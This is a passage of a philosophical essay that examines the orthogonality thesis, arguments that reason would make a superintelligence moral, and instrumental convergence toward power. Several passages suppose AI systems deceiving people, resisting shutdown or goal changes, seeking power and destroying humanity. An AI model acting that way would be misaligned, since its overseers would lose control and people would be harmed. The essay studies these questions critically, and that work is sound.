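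The strong form could turn out to be false. Perhaps an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if a blind spot stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and perhaps that blind spot would make it worse at science. Someone making paperclips for the money would not need the blind spot. Yudkowsky says it would also count against the strong form if agents with most goals had special difficulty keeping those goals or building successors that shared them.

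The strong form used to be stated as a claim about building such agents. The Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis* page said there was no extra difficulty in "creating" an agent with a given goal, but its revision history shows that Yudkowsky changed this in November 2023 to no extra difficulty in "the existence of" one. The newer wording is easier to defend because it concerns the thinking the agent has to do, not the work of building it.

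Yudkowsky argues, among other things, from the vast number of possible minds. If describing a mind takes a million bits, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that no mind has some property has to hold for all of them. He admits that this argument is very general. It also fails if something rules the property out, just as none of the infinitely many even numbers is odd.

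He argues more specifically from mathematical descriptions of agents that can reason about themselves and keep their goals stable, all of which leave the choice of utility function open. The most recent ones he mentions, from early 2017, need computing time that grows roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements the agent considers. If the time were 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, a statement of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps, and one of size 10 would take a number of steps with 309 digits. Nobody could use such an agent, but anyone who thinks that all practical agents will value life has to explain why researchers could make the method efficient for protecting life and not for making paperclips.

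The older wording, about creating agents, faces a practical objection. *orthogonality is expensive* points out that many AI systems learn what to do directly from rewards, without separate parts for knowledge, goals and planning. They are like a commuter who knows one route by heart and needs no map, but is lost if her office moves. A driver who plans every trip from a map can go anywhere, but has to do extra work each time. Developers often prefer the kind of system that does less work, and its skills may be of little use for a new goal.

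Replies to the post argued that this misunderstands the thesis, which is that for every goal, some possible agent could have it, not that every agent could take on any goal. A second commuter could know the way to a different office equally well. This answers the objection about possibility, but it doesn't show that all goals are equally easy to train, and they probably aren't. A developer can check in a moment whether a program has won a game of chess, but might need years to find out whether a program has made a town happier.

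Critics complain that people who write about the dangers of AI conflate these claims, defending the possibility of a superintelligence with alien goals, which few people dispute, and then writing as if they had shown that such goals are probable. The complaint has some basis. In the paper that introduced the thesis, Bostrom also says that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand than one with human-like values. The thesis doesn't support that claim about difficulty. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" could mean that intelligence rules out very few goals, or that knowing how intelligent an agent is tells us almost nothing about what it wants. His arguments are about the first. He concludes that we can't rely on an agent to be moral just because it is superintelligent, but the possibility of an immoral superintelligence doesn't establish this,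 just as the possibility that a bridge will collapse doesn't mean that people can't rely on it.

In their defence, Armstrong and Yudkowsky both warn against this. Armstrong says the main use of the thesis for AI designers is to remind them that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Yudkowsky says it implies nothing about which machines researchers will want to build. Both were also arguing against people who thought a superintelligence would automatically be moral, and showing that it might not be is enough to answer them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is especially careful. It takes the thesis to be that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goals, and concludes only that we shouldn't be extremely confident about what such a system will do before we use it.

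Some opponents of the thesis make the same mistake in reverse, treating what is unlikely as impossible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios that rely on the thesis "highly unrealistic", because what an evolved creature learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may be a good reason to think sand-counters are unlikely to evolve, but it doesn't show that nobody could make one. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* avoids this mistake by granting that such minds are possible and arguing only about which ones would survive competition.

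To argue that bad goals are likely and not just possible, some writers add that the range of possible goals is enormous and only a tiny part of it is compatible with human survival. A goal picked at random would therefore almost certainly be a bad one. But developers don't pick goals at random. Nearly every ten-digit telephone number belongs to a stranger, yet most calls reach the right person because callers dial the number they want. The best reply is that a small error may be enough to produce a bad goal, just as one wrong digit is enough to reach a stranger. So the probability depends on how precisely developers can control a machine's goals and how much harm a small error would do, and the thesis doesn't help answer either question.

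### What the thesis leaves open

Intelligence and good conduct could be strongly correlated even if the thesis is true. Suppose that 95 of every 100 highly capable machines were kind, compared with 50 of every 100 weak ones. Learning that a machine was highly capable would then be evidence that it was kind, but the other five would still show that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. The thesis would be true even if all 100 were kind, as long as an equally capable but unkind machine was possible.

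Bostrom's thesis is easy to misread as saying that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, because "orthogonal" can mean "uncorrelated" in statistics. *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects what he calls the "practical version" of the thesis. He argues that people who accept it can't regard education and knowledge as ways to make anyone morally better. This is a good objection to the claim of no correlation, but Bostrom's thesis allows education to improve most people morally.

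Armstrong begins with examples that seem to be about whether intelligence correlates with ethics. Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii, the microbiologist who ran Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners, did great evil. Armstrong says only that such cases hint that intelligence has no strong effect on ethics. A few famous examples can't establish that, but they do show that highly intelligent humans can behave badly.

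The thesis is also compatible with moral realism. Yudkowsky's paperclip-maker answers only factual questions, such as which action would lead to the most paperclips. It never considers whether human life is more valuable than paperclips, so it doesn't disagree with us about that, and its behaviour is no evidence against moral realism.

Yudkowsky thinks the orthogonality thesis contradicts one view about morality, that anyone who understands what is right must be motivated by it. Bostrom thinks even this view may be compatible with the thesis, because a machine could be superb at planning but lack some other faculty it needs to fully understand moral facts. They disagree partly about what counts as understanding. Yudkowsky's machine can predict very accurately everything people will say and think about right and wrong, but a defender of the view could still deny that the machine understands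 right and wrong.

The thesis also does not imply that good goals are hard to instil. A programmer could write a word processor that inserts insults into every letter, but could easily write one that doesn't. Yudkowsky uses the thesis to argue both that people can build a nice AI and that, if they try and fail, the AI won't decide to be nice anyway. The first conclusion would be in doubt if, for example, every advanced machine came to value only its own survival.

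The thesis could therefore fail in a way that made things worse for humans. The AI researcher Paul Christiano takes one such possibility seriously, though he doesn't think it's the most likely, according to Yudkowsky, who cautions that he may be misquoting him. Perhaps a powerful machine that retrains itself can keep only certain goals stable, such as goals about its own sensory data, because it can't check its progress towards the others well enough. Goals that are good for humans might be among those it can't keep stable.

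## Would reason lead a superintelligence to moral goals?

The orthogonality thesis could also be false in a way that protects humans, if good enough reasoning would lead any agent to morality. Some philosophers think that anyone who acts has already accepted a moral rule, even without noticing. This is a form of constitutivism, the view that being an agent commits one to certain norms. Others think that moral truths exist and that a mind much better than ours would find them and act on them. Neither argument depends on what an agent wants, so if either works, it applies even to a machine whose only goal is to count sand.

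### Gewirth's argument from action

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth worked out the argument from action in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He imagines an agent with no moral beliefs and asks what it has to accept, from its own point of view, just because it does things for a purpose. Pomona College's *Gewirth’s Argument* (2019), a handout for an ethics course, sets out the first part in steps like these:

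1. I do X for a purpose, E.
2. E is good.
3. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, since I can't pursue any purpose without them.
4. So I must have both of them.
5. So I have a right to each of them.
6. Other people therefore have a duty, at the very least, not to take them away or get in their way.

"Good" in step 2 means only that the agent thinks E is worth pursuing, so a burglar can call burglary good. Freedom is control over one's own behaviour, and well-being covers the general conditions of successful action, such as life and health. Gewirth calls the rights in step 5 "prudential" because the agent claims them for the sake of its own purposes and doesn't yet care about anyone else's.

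Gewirth explains in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* how these rights become moral ones. The agent claims them because it is an agent with purposes. If that is reason enough for it to have the rights, then every other agent with purposes has them too, and it must grant them to all the others. He calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires every agent to act in accord with other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as its own. In his view, an agent that rejects this principle contradicts itself.

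A superintelligence might claim the rights to freedom and well-being for itself alone, on the grounds that it is so intelligent. Gewirth answers that it would need freedom and well-being just as much if it were less intelligent, so its intelligence can't be its real reason for claiming the rights. But a machine might sincerely believe that rights belong to whoever is most intelligent. That belief would be consistent as long as the machine accepted that it would lose its rights if a more intelligent machine came along.

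The main difficulty is the step from "I must have freedom and well-being" to "I have a right to them". Gewirth defends it by arguing that denying the right leads to a contradiction. If other people have no duty to leave my freedom and well-being alone, they may interfere with them, and so it is permissible that I lack them. That contradicts my earlier claim that I must have them.

This works only if "must" and "permissible" belong to the same set of rules, and they don't seem to. The "must" in step 4 expresses a need, as when a burglar says he must have a ladder to reach a window. "Permissible" means nobody breaks a rule. The burglar can consistently believe he must have the ladder and that its owner does nothing wrong by locking it in a shed. Pomona College's course notes use the example of someone who needs a heart transplant to live. He isn't logically committed to thinking he has a right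 to the heart, because he could want it desperately and still think the hospital was right to give it to a patient who had waited longer.

A defender can reply that the burglar could give up burglary, but no agent can give up all of its purposes, so no agent can be indifferent to losing its freedom or its life. That is true, but an agent can oppose something without thinking that whoever does it violates a duty. For example, two castaways may fight over the only life jacket because each needs it for everything else he hopes to do, yet each can regard the other as a rival and not as a wrongdoer.

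Suppose each castaway says "he ought to leave it to me", meaning only that his own purposes require it. By Gewirth's test, each must admit that the other can say the same for an equally good reason, but this gives neither of them a reason to give way. A castaway's need supports only a weak claim, which binds no one when everybody makes it, and not a right that other people must respect. Per Bauhn, who defended Gewirth in 2024, counts the move from prudential to moral claims as one of the argument's two critical steps and notes that it has attracted much criticism.

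### Kornai's theorem for machines

The computational linguist András Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposed using Gewirth's principle to restrain artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least human abilities across the board. He starts from the limits that mathematics already places on any machine. A machine that tries to square the circle with ruler and compass will fail, because mathematicians have proved that this is impossible, and we can predict its failure without knowing its utility function or how it works. Kornai hopes that a formal proof of Gewirth's principle would likewise let us predict that no artificial general intelligence will attack our freedom and well-being.

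Kornai thinks only a proof could be reliable enough. He estimates that safety from extinction requires no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, while the best physical measurements are accurate to about 12 digits. Published mathematics isn't reliable enough either, since long proofs sometimes contain errors that nobody notices for a decade. He therefore wants a short proof that a computer can check. Producing one would be difficult, because Gewirth took 380 pages to set out the argument, and Kornai's whole proposal is conditional on somebody doing so.

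In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a system that checks proofs mechanically. In 2019 they added a proof of a stronger variant of the principle. Such work can show that a conclusion follows from a set of axioms and definitions. But those axioms and definitions have to link needing something to having a right to it, and an agent that doesn't accept that link can reject the conclusion without contradicting itself.

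The comparison with squaring the circle also fails. The geometrical theorem rules out an action, because no sequence of steps with ruler and compass will produce a square with the same area as the circle. Gewirth's principle would show only that a machine can't act in certain ways without contradicting itself. The machine could understand the proof, accept that it was contradicting itself, and carry on. Kornai acknowledges this, calling the pain of contradiction "relatively mild" and pointing out that people often do what they know they shouldn't, such as eating cheesecake. Robert Nozick had made a similar point, that philosophers can offer only rational reasons to be rational.

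Kornai suggests that more intelligent machines, which would follow the argument, could restrain the rest. He also hopes for a second theorem, showing that no system of logic can prove more than its rivals without also proving Gewirth's principle. Machines that rejected the principle would then be worse at reasoning in general and would lose out to those that accepted it. He admits this is speculative. But even with such a theorem, a machine could use the more powerful logic for engineering and ignore the one result about how to treat people, without losing any ability.

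The principle protects agents with purposes, and a superintelligence might not count humans among them. People rarely worry about the freedom of goldfish, and have often excused cruelty to other people by declaring them subhuman. Kornai considers building machines with a deep ability to recognise human agents, or proving that any agent ought to give possible agents the benefit of the doubt. Either would be separate work from proving the principle itself.

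### Korsgaard's version and the "shmagent"

Korsgaard, who thought that even the means-end rule needs support from required ends, also tries to derive morality from what it is to be an agent. *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) begins with people's ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need reasons, which they find in descriptions under which they value themselves. A nurse, for example, stays late with a patient because she is a nurse. If she asks why being a nurse should matter to her, Korsgaard answers that she needs some such identity to have any reasons, and that she needs it because she is a creature that reflects. So if she takes any of her reasons seriously, she must value her own humanity, meaning her capacity to choose ends. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so the nurse must value humanity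 in other people too.

If this is right, and a machine must be a coherent agent to be intelligent, every superintelligence will be ethical. The philosopher Steve Petersen draws this inference in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) but calls the view highly controversial. He cites Allan Gibbard's reply to Korsgaard that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. This Caligula can step back from his desires, approve of them and value his own capacity to choose. When a victim screams, he understands that the victim has a reason to want the pain to stop. He denies only that this gives *him* a reason to stop it. Korsgaard would say that he can't both understand the scream as another person's and treat it as mere noise, and for most people that is probably true. But it is hard to find a contradiction in Caligula's beliefs. Like Gewirth's argument, Korsgaard's runs into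 difficulty in moving from the agent's own case to everyone else's.

David Enoch raised a different objection in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), which applies even if that move succeeds. Suppose that being an agent does require valuing everyone's humanity. Someone could reply that they are content to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks this commitment. The rules of chess give you a reason to protect your king only if you have a reason to play chess. Enoch argues that the rules of agency likewise matter only to someone with a reason to be an agent, and that constitutivists haven't provided that reason.

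Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that agency isn't a game one can leave. A chess player can stop playing, but someone who considers whether to be an agent is already acting as one. In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Deryck Beyleveld defends the related claim that an agent who refuses to accept Gewirth's principle implies that it is not an agent. The refusal undermines itself because refusing is something an agent does.

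This is a good reply to a person who is thinking about how to live. Enoch can still answer that being unable to leave a game gives nobody a reason to care about playing it well. A machine may also never think about how to live. The sand-counter can compare the likely results of its options and choose the highest count without ever asking whether to be an agent. A constitutivist may reasonably define "agent" so that this machine is only a shmagent, but it will still dig up the beach and be just as dangerous to anyone in its way.

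For constitutivism to protect anyone, it would also have to show that shmagents can't plan as well as agents. This is somewhat plausible, because a machine that dropped every plan halfway through would achieve very little. A capable planner therefore probably has to give its earlier decisions some authority over its later ones. But this only requires consistency within the planner's own projects, which gives it no reason to respect anyone else's.

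### Moral truth, knowledge and motivation

The other route to a moral superintelligence goes through knowledge. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined it as one of four challenges to the orthogonality thesis and the claims that usually go with it. The argument has three premises:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks (moral realism).
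2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
3. Whoever sincerely judges that an act is right is thereby motivated to do it (motivational internalism).

If all three are true, a superintelligence will know what is right and have some motivation to do it. To conclude that it *will* do what is right, we need to strengthen the third premise so that the moral motivation outweighs any other, such as a desire to count sand. In a later paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström includes this stronger requirement and calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He isn't persuaded by it, and remarks that it would make the universe a wonderfully benign place, where the laws of nature guaranteed that any intelligent enough arrangement of matter would strive for the good.

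The premises are not eccentric, however. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), reports how metaethicists, the philosophers who specialise in these questions, answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey:

| | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the opposite | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral realism** | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| **Moral internalism** | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

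If the answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent of metaethicists would accept both views. The true share is probably lower because, as Dung observes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. This makes sense, since it is easier to imagine someone discovering moral truths and not caring if those truths are there to be discovered. Many internalists also hold weaker views than the argument requires. Many think that other desires can outweigh the motivation that moral judgments provide. Some think that these judgments motivate people only if they are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might not be psychologically normal in any sense that would make moral judgments motivate it.

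Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument but replies that we still couldn't use it to predict how a machine will behave. He considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well but are unmoved by it. An amoralist might be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives good advice, yet feels no inclination to follow that advice. Strong internalists usually accept that such people can exist. They deny only that the professor genuinely judges that he ought to keep his promises. Perhaps he uses "ought" to mean only what other people call obligatory, or perhaps he hasn't fully grasped the concept.

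On this reading, internalism is a claim about what we should call a moral judgment. If a superintelligence declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalism would imply that its declaration wasn't a sincere moral judgment. But the view doesn't rule out this outcome, and Dung writes that this "is not comforting".

Häggström's premises can be defended against this objection. The second premise is that a superintelligence would *know* the moral truths, and someone who knows that killing is wrong presumably also judges that it is wrong. If Dung's machine makes no genuine moral judgments, it lacks moral knowledge and so does not satisfy the second premise. But this defence makes the second premise much harder to believe. A superintelligence could plausibly learn to tell right acts from wrong ones as reliably as the best human judge, because that looks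 like a problem of recognition and reasoning. If moral knowledge also includes caring, we need a further reason to think that intelligence produces the caring. The argument seems strong because it is easy to read the second premise as being about knowledge without caring and the third as being about knowledge that includes it.

Someone who isn't sure whether the Tall Order is true can still take it into account. Suppose you would otherwise put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent, and you think there is one chance in ten that the Tall Order is true and would prevent it. Your estimate would then fall to 18 per cent. Häggström reasons in much this way, though without these numbers, and concludes that the possibility reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

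### Does "intelligence" mean two things?

Vincent Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI depends on an ambiguity. In their summary, the argument's two premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Its conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

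Müller and Cannon accept each premise on its own. But people who predict that AI will escape our control imagine something like a human mind with more of every ability, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is usually defended using instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means general intelligence in both, Müller and Cannon doubt the second premise, the orthogonality thesis, because humans can examine and revise their goals, and a machine that surpassed humans in every domain should be able to do this too.

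Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary descendant of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who warn about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could win by bribing its opponent, and perhaps that killing everybody would improve its chances. Yet they don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon say this limit on its insight looks arbitrary.

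A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion of the paper, pointed out that most people who worry about AI think only that it *could* escape human control, not that it certainly would. This weakens the first premise but doesn't settle whether a machine capable of escaping would also reject its goals on reflection.

Häggström replies that a superintelligence could examine its final goal but would rarely have a motive to change it. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would judge any alternative goal, such as preserving ecosystems, by how many paperclips it would lead to.

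Häggström also answers the claim that there are thoughts the Go program can't reach. The program can *consider* the proposition that killing everyone is bad, just as it can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. It accepts either proposition only if it thinks the proposition is true, and intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the proposition that killing everyone is bad is false when the number of wins stays the same.

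Häggström's first answer is too quick, because people who say that killing everyone is bad aren't talking about Go. He addresses this by defining "bad" independently of the machine's goal, for example as reducing the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine can certainly discover that killing everyone would be bad in this sense. He thinks its likely reaction would be "Yes, but so what", which seems a better answer than his first. A machine that fully understood this fact could still be unmoved by it if it had no desire to which the fact was relevant.

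Müller and Cannon use two cases to explain general intelligence. In the first, a foot soldier looks for good ways to follow orders, while a general keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general considers much more than the soldier does, but she never asks whether her side ought to win. In the second, an adult plays chess with a young child and lets the child win. The adult sets aside the aim of winning, but she does so because she already cares more about the child's enjoyment. When she takes a wider view, she finds other things that she values. A machine with only one final goal would find no other values, however wide a view it took.

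Häggström admits that part of his defence is circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligence with the narrow goal of making paperclips couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was better, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. But this answer assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which anyone who accepts the Tall Order denies.

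Häggström also assumes that agents have a reason to protect their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this. Without that reason, the paperclip machine might not resist a change to its goals as firmly as he expects. But that would not give it a reason to adopt a moral goal, and its goals might change in any direction.

Humans do change their final goals after reflection, as Müller and Cannon insist. One explanation Dung offers is that our real final goals are basic drives for things like food and oxygen, which we don't revise. That seems wrong, as some people fast to death for a cause. His other explanation is that humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence might be independent of final goals in AI even if it isn't in us. This is more convincing. People usually have many vague and conflicting ends, which give them both a reason to reconsider their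 goals and a basis for doing so. How far this applies to a machine depends on how many ends it has and how it got them.

### Learning morality along with everything else

In a 2020 paper that Dung quotes, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If they do, morality and intelligence could be connected without any agent having to argue itself out of its goals. Moral responsiveness could then be a deep feature of highly intelligent machines, "not easily removed without serious impairment" of their other abilities. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths also have cognitive deficits.

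Railton's hypothesis is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because he doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. But if the hypothesis is right, machines that became superintelligent through learning would probably have learned decency too, which would weaken the inference from the orthogonality thesis to a serious risk.

Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning doesn't give an agent moral goals. A machine might answer every question about what one ought to do and not care about the answers. This is right about moral reasoning, but Railton's hypothesis is about being "appropriately responsive", which might include caring. If the same learning process produces both moral understanding and moral concern, the distinction between them doesn't refute Railton. An objector has to argue that a machine could, in practice, learn the understanding without the concern.

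The evidence from psychopaths is a weak guide to whether reason would lead a superintelligence to moral goals. People who lose their sense of smell usually lose much of their sense of taste too, but that is due to how human bodies work, and a chemist can build a sensor for one without the other. Similarly, the abilities that fail together in psychopaths may depend on some part of the human brain that a machine would lack. A human child also depends for years on people who expect it to be considerate, so it learns about the world and learns to get on with others at the same time. Railton's hypothesis is best treated as a prediction about machines that learn in conditions roughly like a child's.

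Scott Aaronson offers a historical argument for a link between intelligence and morality. As Dung reports it, large parts of the German population supported the Nazis, but very few of the twentieth century's great scientists did, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is suggestive, but many of the leading scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the regime had driven them from their posts. Einstein didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose a government that was persecuting him. Those who objected on principle had also grown up among people who thought cruelty was wrong, so they were reasoning from values they already had.

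### The realist's best case

A moral realist can make a bolder argument than Railton's. To take over the world, a machine would need to know a great deal of mathematics and understand what is possible. We can't observe numbers or possibilities, but we can learn about them by reasoning, even though that ability evolved to help us find food and mates. Reasoning has also led people to reject evolved instincts, including some forms of disgust and hostility to strangers. If moral truths resemble mathematical ones, it would be odd for a machine to master mathematics and remain ignorant of morality.

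The realist can add that imagining a brilliant machine devoted to paperclips proves little. We can also imagine a being that denies evolution but is brilliant at everything else. Some intelligent people do deny evolution, but we would still expect a superintelligence to accept it, because the same general skill in weighing evidence applies there too. Aaronson points out that, according to the people most worried about AI, the paperclip machine would understand moral philosophy better than any human, if only to deceive us. He accepts that it might never use this knowledge to question its own goal, but says this isn't obvious.

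These are good reasons to doubt that a thought experiment can settle what a superintelligence's motives would probably be. Someone who is fairly confident that there are moral truths should also be more hopeful about those motives than someone who isn't. But mathematical and scientific errors interfere with almost any goal, which gives a machine a reason to correct them that it may lack for moral errors. If an engineer gets her sums wrong, her bridge can fall down. If a machine believes in creationism, it will make bad predictions about how bacteria become resistant to drugs. Wrongly believing that suffering doesn't matter wouldn't make any of the machine's predictions fail or reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

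Reasoning can also expose errors by finding contradictions, which works well in mathematics. But a false moral view can be consistent, as the coherent Caligula suggests. Two careful thinkers who began with very different values could each remove every inconsistency from their beliefs and still disagree. A realist can say that one of them is mistaken, but she needs to explain why more intelligence would reveal which one. The argument so far has relied on the ability to spot contradictions and predict events.

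A moral realist might answer that a really rational being sees that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Most of us do feel that we see this. Someone who had never felt pleasure might need to experience it first, and a machine might seek out the experience after hearing so many people praise it. But "really rational" now includes having the right values. A fully rational machine would then be moral, but we would have no reason to expect a powerful machine to be fully rational. The realist needs to show that a machine can't become very good at science, strategy and persuasion without also coming to see what is worth pursuing. The comparison with mathematics doesn't show that, because mathematics is useful for all three.

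Motivation is a separate problem, since a machine could see that happiness is objectively worth pursuing and still go on making paperclips. The realist can call such a machine irrational, as Parfit called the man who didn't care about future Tuesdays. That may be right, but Parfit's man can still plan his operations around his preferences, and the machine's irrationality needn't make it less dangerous.

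### Petersen's argument from complicated goals

Petersen's argument for moral superintelligence is meant to avoid these problems by starting from something the machine needs anyway, a clear idea of its own goal. Even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, and whether a paperclip still counts if it is only 20 nanometres long, if it is so flimsy that it would snap, or if there is no paper left in the world and nobody to use it. Programmers couldn't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to work out the rest for itself.

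Petersen argues that a machine could learn its final goal by aiming for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and possible goals together until they fit. This is his answer to what he calls "Hume's dilemma": if a machine revises its goal to meet some standard, that standard was its real goal all along, and if it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. He thinks coherence avoids the dilemma because it is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. The machine would discover what its final goal consists of, much as a retired teacher who wants to be useful to her town might work out what being useful involves.

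Petersen then argues that a coherent plan requires the machine to cooperate with its future selves. Because software can copy itself, split and merge, the machine has no sharp boundary between a future self and a separate descendant, so he argues that it will treat all of them as part of one continuing project. It will also recognize that its designers began the project, so it has to consider what they wanted, which was presumably paperclips that somebody could use. The designers' goals in turn overlap with other people's, again without a sharp boundary. The machine therefore ends up looking for the most coherent way to combine everybody's goals, and Petersen thinks that this is ethical reasoning, or very close to it.

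The first stage of the argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 2016. Language models have learned from examples how people use ordinary words, and they can distinguish a useful paperclip from a useless one without reconciling the goals of all humanity. A machine could use that understanding without working out why anybody wanted paperclips, and understanding only the word's ordinary meaning might not require it to care about its designers' purposes either.

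The backward step is harder to accept. Humans know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, and many of them use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood their own goals. Natural selection has no intentions, so a better comparison may be a son whose parents raised him to run the family farm. He knows what they wanted and how it shaped his upbringing, but he isn't incoherent if he becomes a pianist. Knowing where a goal came from helps an agent interpret it only if the agent already wants to carry on the project. If the designers have built in a wish to do what they intended, the machine may well behave as Petersen hopes, but in large part because of that wish.

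Even a machine that wants to respect everyone's goals has to decide how to weigh them. A billion people might want a beach for swimming and one might want it for paperclips. The machine could count heads, weigh the strength of each desire, or give priority to its designer. These policies are all coherent, but they lead to different results. Coherence requires only that the machine choose a policy that fits the rest of its views, so the choice still depends on what those views are.

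Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30 per cent, because his argument needs several plausible claims to be true together. Six independent claims, each 80 per cent likely, would have about a 26 per cent chance of all being true. He also excludes machines with goals simple enough to specify in full. If programmers could define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, within exact tolerances, and if the goal of maximising the number of such objects were enough to start a superintelligence, he says "we would still be in serious trouble".

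### A moral machine might not spare us

Whether a moral superintelligence would leave humans alone depends on what the moral truths are, though people who hope that reason would make a superintelligence moral usually assume that it would. Kornai mentions machines that might decide, for moral reasons, to remove all of humanity except one family and start again. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it, and they add that extinction might come about without harming anyone.

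Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires producing as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a machine that followed this morality would have reason to convert all the matter it could reach, including us, into "hedonium", the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second.

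Bostrom suggests a compromise for designers who suspect that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. They could let the machine convert almost the whole accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, into hedonium but set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals. Designers could make this arrangement only if the Tall Order were false and they were free to choose the machine's goals. If the Tall Order and hedonistic utilitarianism were both true, the machine would convert the Milky Way too, because hedonistic utilitarianism makes no exception for it.

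Häggström also describes a possibility between one compulsory goal and complete freedom, which he credits to comments from Armstrong. A superintelligence that kept revising its goals might settle on any of several stable ones, depending on where it began, as rain falling on different sides of a ridge ends up in different rivers. Reason would then limit which final goals were possible without determining which one the machine reached. Its designers would have to find out which starting points led to good goals and make sure that it began at one of them.

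## Do learning and selection push agents toward shared goals?

A brilliant agent whose goal is to count grains of sand may be possible, but how likely one is to arise depends on how agents acquire their goals. People train machines, copy the ones that work well and abandon the rest, and machines may one day compete with each other. These processes could make some goals common and others rare.

### Shared means

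Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because these help them achieve their final ones. For example, the sand-counter and a machine whose final goal is to vaccinate every child both need electricity and accurate information, and neither can do its work if someone destroys it. Steve Omohundro argued for this claim in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012.

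Needing the same things doesn't make the two machines' final goals more similar, and it gives them a reason to fight if there is only one power station. The shared need may also be temporary, because the vaccinating machine will have no use for electricity once it has reached every child, while the sand-counter will need it for as long as there is sand to count.

Most of these shared means are forms of power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tests the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. He defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. To represent complete ignorance about what the agent wants, he gives it a random utility function. Every outcome is equally likely to get a high utility, and any pattern of utilities is possible except one that ranks all outcomes equally.

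Suppose such an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second lets it choose between A and B. If it prefers B, it takes the second door. If it prefers A, the doors are equally good and it picks one at random. A and B are equally likely to be its favourite, so (ignoring ties) it takes the second door three times in four.

Tarsney proves that, given two options, a random agent is always more likely than not to choose one that offers everything the other does and more. If the extra possibilities extend the option's range in every direction, as more money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even run a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving machine could usually get much the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it could also act to change what happens next.

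Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent remove any outcome it likes, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. Which it prefers depends on how easily it is pleased:

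| | Remove one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0** | 1 | 5/6 |
| **Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the other wants the best chance of the one good outcome. If we don't know which kind of agent it is, we can't say which option gives it more useful power. Tarsney proves more generally that we can't use a ranking of every possible situation by power to predict what an agent will probably choose, unless we know more about its goals.

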